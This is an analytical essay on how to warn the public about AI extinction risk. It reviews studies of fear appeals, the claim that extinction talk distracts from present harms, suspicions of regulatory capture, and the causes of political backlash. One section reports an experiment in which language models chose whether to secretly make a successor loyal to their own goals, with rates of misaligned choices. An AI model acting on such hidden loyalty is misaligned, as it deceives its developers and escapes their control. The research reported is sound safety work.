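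The audience was unusual, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. The results cover only half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they disliked the talk, their reactions are missing.

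Kestin and Soares also had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they felt the occasion called for it, or because they had just spent an hour thinking about the subject. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author.

Still, the study is evidence that a blunt warning doesn't always repel people. Soares gave one, along with a fair number of objections, to a room of willing listeners, and few became less worried. Nobody knows whether a milder talk would have persuaded more of them, or whether anyone acted on this one.

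### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to care about a danger unconnected with their own lives. The last seems the most convincing. Hardly anyone searched the internet for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, a danger any parent can imagine. The point about death is weaker because it draws on terror management theory, the idea that people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world when they think about dying. Many Labs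 4 (2022), in which many laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, failed to find the effect.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it also threatens everyone, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count the 1983 television film *The Day After* as a success. They argue that the film worked because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered cities burning in the Second World War. If that is right, a real incident can also make AI risk easier to imagine. They published their test in November 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, so a message about loss of control might do better now than it did in their test.

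Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to care more about AI risk. He and his co-authors think human extinction is possible, and hope that worries about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce that risk. A speaker who follows this plan without ever mentioning extinction is not being candid, since the audience would be surprised to learn the campaign's purpose.

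Trippenbach and colleagues compared different subjects, and Kestin and Soares studied a single talk. Neither team tested whether people respond differently to the same danger when it is described in religious rather than plain language, or as inevitable rather than preventable. Amodei cites no experiment for his advice on either point. The nearest evidence comes from research on health and climate change.

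### Whether fear makes people give up

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which American high-school students each heard one of three talks about tooth decay. The most frightening talk changed the students' reported habits least, and the mildest changed them most. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified. A frightened listener may stop paying attention, become hostile toward the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it or denying that the threat matters.

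In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation of when this happens, the extended parallel process model. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* calls it one of the most widely applied theories of frightening messages. It works as follows:

1. The listener judges the threat: how bad would it be, and could it happen to me? If it seems trivial or remote, the listener ignores the message.
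2. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy: would the proposed action work, and could I carry it out?
3. If both answers are yes, the listener tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated.
4. If either answer is no, the listener tries to control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry with whoever raised it.

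Suppose a voter hears that AI will probably kill her children and that no government can prevent it. Witte's model predicts that she will change the subject or dismiss the speaker as a crank, because the threat is severe and she has been offered nothing to do about it. If the speaker describes the same threat but asks her to support a particular bill, she can act on her fear instead.

The evidence supports only part of this theory. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of those in the comparison groups. The messages worked better when they included a statement about efficacy,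 and when they asked for something people need do only once. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired, even without a statement about efficacy.

Other researchers disagree, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok argued in *Threatening Communication* (2013) that most experiments cannot test the theory, because they don't vary threat and efficacy separately and then measure what people do. In the few that did, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

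Measuring behaviour matters because it is easier to change what people say than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that, on the whole, frightening messages improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference. A particular message can also backfire even if such messages work on average. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children increased people's belief in the false link between vaccines and autism.

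Experiments on climate change test messages of doom more directly, because researchers have varied how a message ends. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students a news article about global warming that ended with either possible solutions or devastation. After the bleak ending, students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical about global warming. After the hopeful ending, students became less sceptical whether or not they held that belief. But in *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues found that pessimistic endings worked better. They aroused more emotion, which made people see a greater risk and become more likely to think that their own actions would help.

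A much larger experiment suggests that how well a warning works depends on what the speaker wants people to do. For *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change got the most people to share information on social media. But when people could have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, none of the approaches made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

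Fear does not reliably paralyse people, so a speaker need not avoid a frightening fact for that reason. The case for offering a remedy is stronger, but most of this research concerns actions that one person can complete, such as getting an injection. Nobody can make AI safe alone, so people have to believe that their government would listen and that other governments would act too. A speaker can at least ask them for one small, specific action, such as writing to their representative about a named bill.

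### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction even if it persuades people, because they think it distracts people from everything else. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

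Lennard made the case again in The Intercept in September 2026, arguing that executives called for a slowdown just as Americans of different parties were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She declines to guess whether the executives believe their warnings, but says that either way the talk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. Ball adds that journalists gave Coxon and Hubinger a lot of space but hardly asked how the two knew what they claimed to know, and assumed that people who build the technology must understand it best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about how news outlets decide who counts as an expert.

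*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into the steps its supporters have to prove. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, supporters would still have to show that the money took attention away from present harms.

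Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, running three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some people read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

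In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about AI catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which would support critics who say catastrophe warnings distract from immediate harms. But that result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and it disappeared when they repeated the test with 4,800 people. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

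This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. But the experiments measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect. Survey respondents can also rate both dangers as very serious, while a legislature has to decide which bill to debate first.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The paper also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

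In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) look for signs of distraction in politics. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, which would have required developers to test their models for catastrophic dangers. Critics said such proposals steered American debate towards speculation.

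These examples show that talk of extinction reached lawmakers, but they don't show that it drew attention away from other harms. The European Union's AI Act, which became law the year after von der Leyen's speech, deals at length with present uses such as hiring and policing. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Settling the question would require comparing how much time, money and staff regulators gave to each kind of harm before and after 2023.

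A speaker can avoid much of this objection by mentioning a present harm that has the same remedy. Outside inspection of AI systems, for example, would help find both biased hiring tools and dangerous agents.

### What speakers stand to gain

Lennard also asks whether the warnings are hype to attract investors, and notes that those who profit from the AI boom and those who profit from spending on AI safety are likely to be the same people. Another suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. If a law required an audit that cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 25 per cent. The large company might therefore welcome the law.

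JD Vance raised this suspicion in Paris in 2025, when he said that if a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The question is sensible, and listeners can check the answer by looking at who would have to obey the rules. Amodei points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both AI transparency laws, exempt companies with annual revenue under $500 million, so they apply to Anthropic but not to start-ups. His favourite example of a good rule, export controls on chips, mainly hurts Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That doesn't make it a bad rule, but he should expect listeners to ask whom it benefits.

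*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* mentions agreements in which OpenAI restricted what people could say about harms of every kind. This is evidence against the theory that AI companies use extinction warnings as marketing, because a company that wanted its staff to spread such warnings would be unlikely to restrict them this way. However, fear can hurt sales one year and help them another.

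The polling evidence on trust is thin. In a July 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82 per cent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI, nearly as many had confidence in the military, and Facebook came last. Both surveys are old, and both asked who should be in charge of AI rather than whose warnings people believe. Neither asked about employees who speak out against their own company.

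An older experiment suggests why such employees might be persuasive. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an argument about the powers of the courts, and told some of them it came from a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, since he had nothing to gain.

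Coxon gave up his job, so his warning was more like the criminal's call for stronger courts. Amodei's interests are harder to judge, because a frightening speech might drive away customers or impress investors. He can help listeners by saying what he stands to gain and by asking for rules that would burden his own company. An academic should do the same, since research grants are also an interest. Admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust in a speaker only slightly, as the experiments on numerical ranges found, but it does not tell listeners what the speaker stands to gain financially.

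### Who caused the backlash

Amodei blames extreme language for the political backlash, while Mowshowitz mainly blames a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. On thezvi, he also blames the passage of time, because people who are still alive a year after hearing a warning tend to conclude that it was exaggerated. He admits mistakes on his own side, including the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause and some proposed laws that would have covered models that were too small.

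Neither offers much evidence, but their accounts predict different things. If extreme language repelled people, the public, who heard it, should have become less worried about AI. If economic interests were responsible, the change should have been greatest among politicians, whom companies lobby.

The limited evidence fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than Amodei's. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60 per cent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure held steady, though they also mention surveys in which worry about AI declined. Amodei says in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI. Near the end of the same essay, he writes that there is so much money to be made from AI that even the simplest measures struggle to get through, which is much closer to Mowshowitz's explanation than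 to the one Amodei gave at the beginning.

News coverage also gives some reason to doubt Amodei's account of who was doing the talking. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Coverage rose tenfold and linked AI more closely with danger, as Amodei remembers. But it also came to centre more on experts and political leaders, who are not obviously the "least sensible voices". The study did not cover social media, though, where Amodei says the worst of it happened, and its articles end in May 2023.

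The timing of the money fits poorly with a simple version of Mowshowitz's account. The best-known political fund against AI regulation, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million in August 2025, six months after Vance's speech in Paris. The fund can't have caused that change, though companies and investors had already lobbied hard against SB 1047 in 2024. At about the same time as the change, Donald Trump also won an election, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that made many Americans worry about falling behind.

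The two explanations could both be true. A lobbyist who wants to defeat a bill will look for the wildest thing any of its supporters has said, so extreme language may have helped people who would have opposed regulation anyway. Milder language would then have made their work harder but not stopped them.

In September 2026, Hubinger and Coxon spoke about extinction more plainly than most people in the industry ever had, and by the end of November the prospects for AI laws had improved. That doesn't fit the idea that blunt warnings always set a cause back. But the attack on Hugging Face came first, and it may have done more to change minds than anything they said.

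### Whether belief in doom is self-fulfilling

Amodei also calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling. That is true only if the belief changes behavior in a way that makes disaster more likely. He may mean the behavior of people or of AI models, which learn from what people write, and the evidence is quite different in each case.

People who believe in doom might plausibly stop looking for remedies or join the race themselves, but the studies described so far show neither. At Harvard, perceived risk and support for action rose together, and the share of people who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But a high estimate of the risk did not make someone a fatalist, because Kestin and Soares had asked people to assume that nobody would restrain the companies. Someone could answer "95 per cent" and still be confident that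 governments would step in. A frightening prediction can also prompt people to prevent what it predicts, as the warnings about Y2K may have done.

For models, researchers have run a direct test of Amodei's worry that a model might imitate the rebellious machines it reads about. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each:

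- The ordinary version learned from normal web text.
- For the filtered version, they removed most text about AI, including fiction about evil machines. This affected about 9 per cent of the documents.
- For a third version, they added invented documents in which AI systems misbehave. These made up about 1 per cent of the text.
- For a fourth, they added about as many documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

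They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, based on the forecast "AI 2027", the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based questions.

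| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good AI had a very large effect, even on questions about situations they did not cover, while the stories of bad AI had a small effect that disappeared on the textbook questions. The stories of bad AI raised the rate at which the model chose the misaligned option from 45 to 51 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from picking at random between two options.

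Tice and colleagues then gave each model further training to make it helpful and safe, as companies do. Afterwards, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. However, some models given the bad stories only near the end of their basic training still behaved worse afterwards. The benefit of the good stories lasted. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good stories.

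The experiment is limited because its models are far weaker than the ones companies now sell. The models also only chose between two written answers, which is very different from attacking another company's computers. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance.

The filtered model behaved better than the ordinary one, so what people write about AI probably affects models. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including ordinary news, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from removing warnings. One writer's share of the training text is also tiny. A 1,000-word newspaper article is about 1,300 tokens, less than three billionths of the total for one of these models.

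A speaker therefore has little reason to keep quiet for the sake of future models. Developers choose what their models read and can add good examples or remove bad ones. If people stopped discussing the danger in public, voters would not hear about it either. Novelists who want to help could write about an AI system that has the chance to seize power and turns it down, since Tice and colleagues' good stories often had this plot.

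### Testing two versions of a message

A speaker who wonders whether "inevitable" puts people off can find out for a modest sum. The test needs two versions that differ in only one respect, such as these:

> Version A: "Companies are building AI that will escape human control. Please ask your representative to support outside inspections."
>
> Version B: "Companies are building AI that could escape human control. Please ask your representative to support outside inspections."

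To test religious wording, the speaker would keep "could" in both versions and change the imagery instead. The test then goes like this:

1. Recruit people from the audience the speaker wants to reach. Colleagues will not do, because they already know what the speaker means.
2. Decide at random who reads which version, and have a third group read something unrelated. The third group shows what people thought anyway.
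3. Check comprehension before asking for opinions. Readers should say in their own words what might happen, whether anyone can prevent it, and how sure the speaker seems to be.
4. Ask how worried they are, whether they think inspections would work, whether they trust the speaker, and what they think the speaker stands to gain.
5. Give them a chance to act, such as a button that sends a letter to their representative, and count how many use it. Many people who say they would write a letter never do.
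6. Ask the main questions again two weeks later, because the effect of a message often fades.

The speaker should decide in advance which result matters most, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one looks best. If 10 per cent of one group sends the letter and 15 per cent of the other does, a test needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Someone who can't afford that can still ask ten strangers to read a draft and explain it back. This won't show which version persuades better, but it is enough to reveal a sentence that nearly everyone misunderstands.

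The speaker should put comprehension before persuasion when she chooses between the versions. If version A gets more letters but half its readers wrongly think she is certain of disaster, she should not use it. She could instead make the request in version B more specific, for example by naming a bill and the date of the vote, and test the revision against the original.
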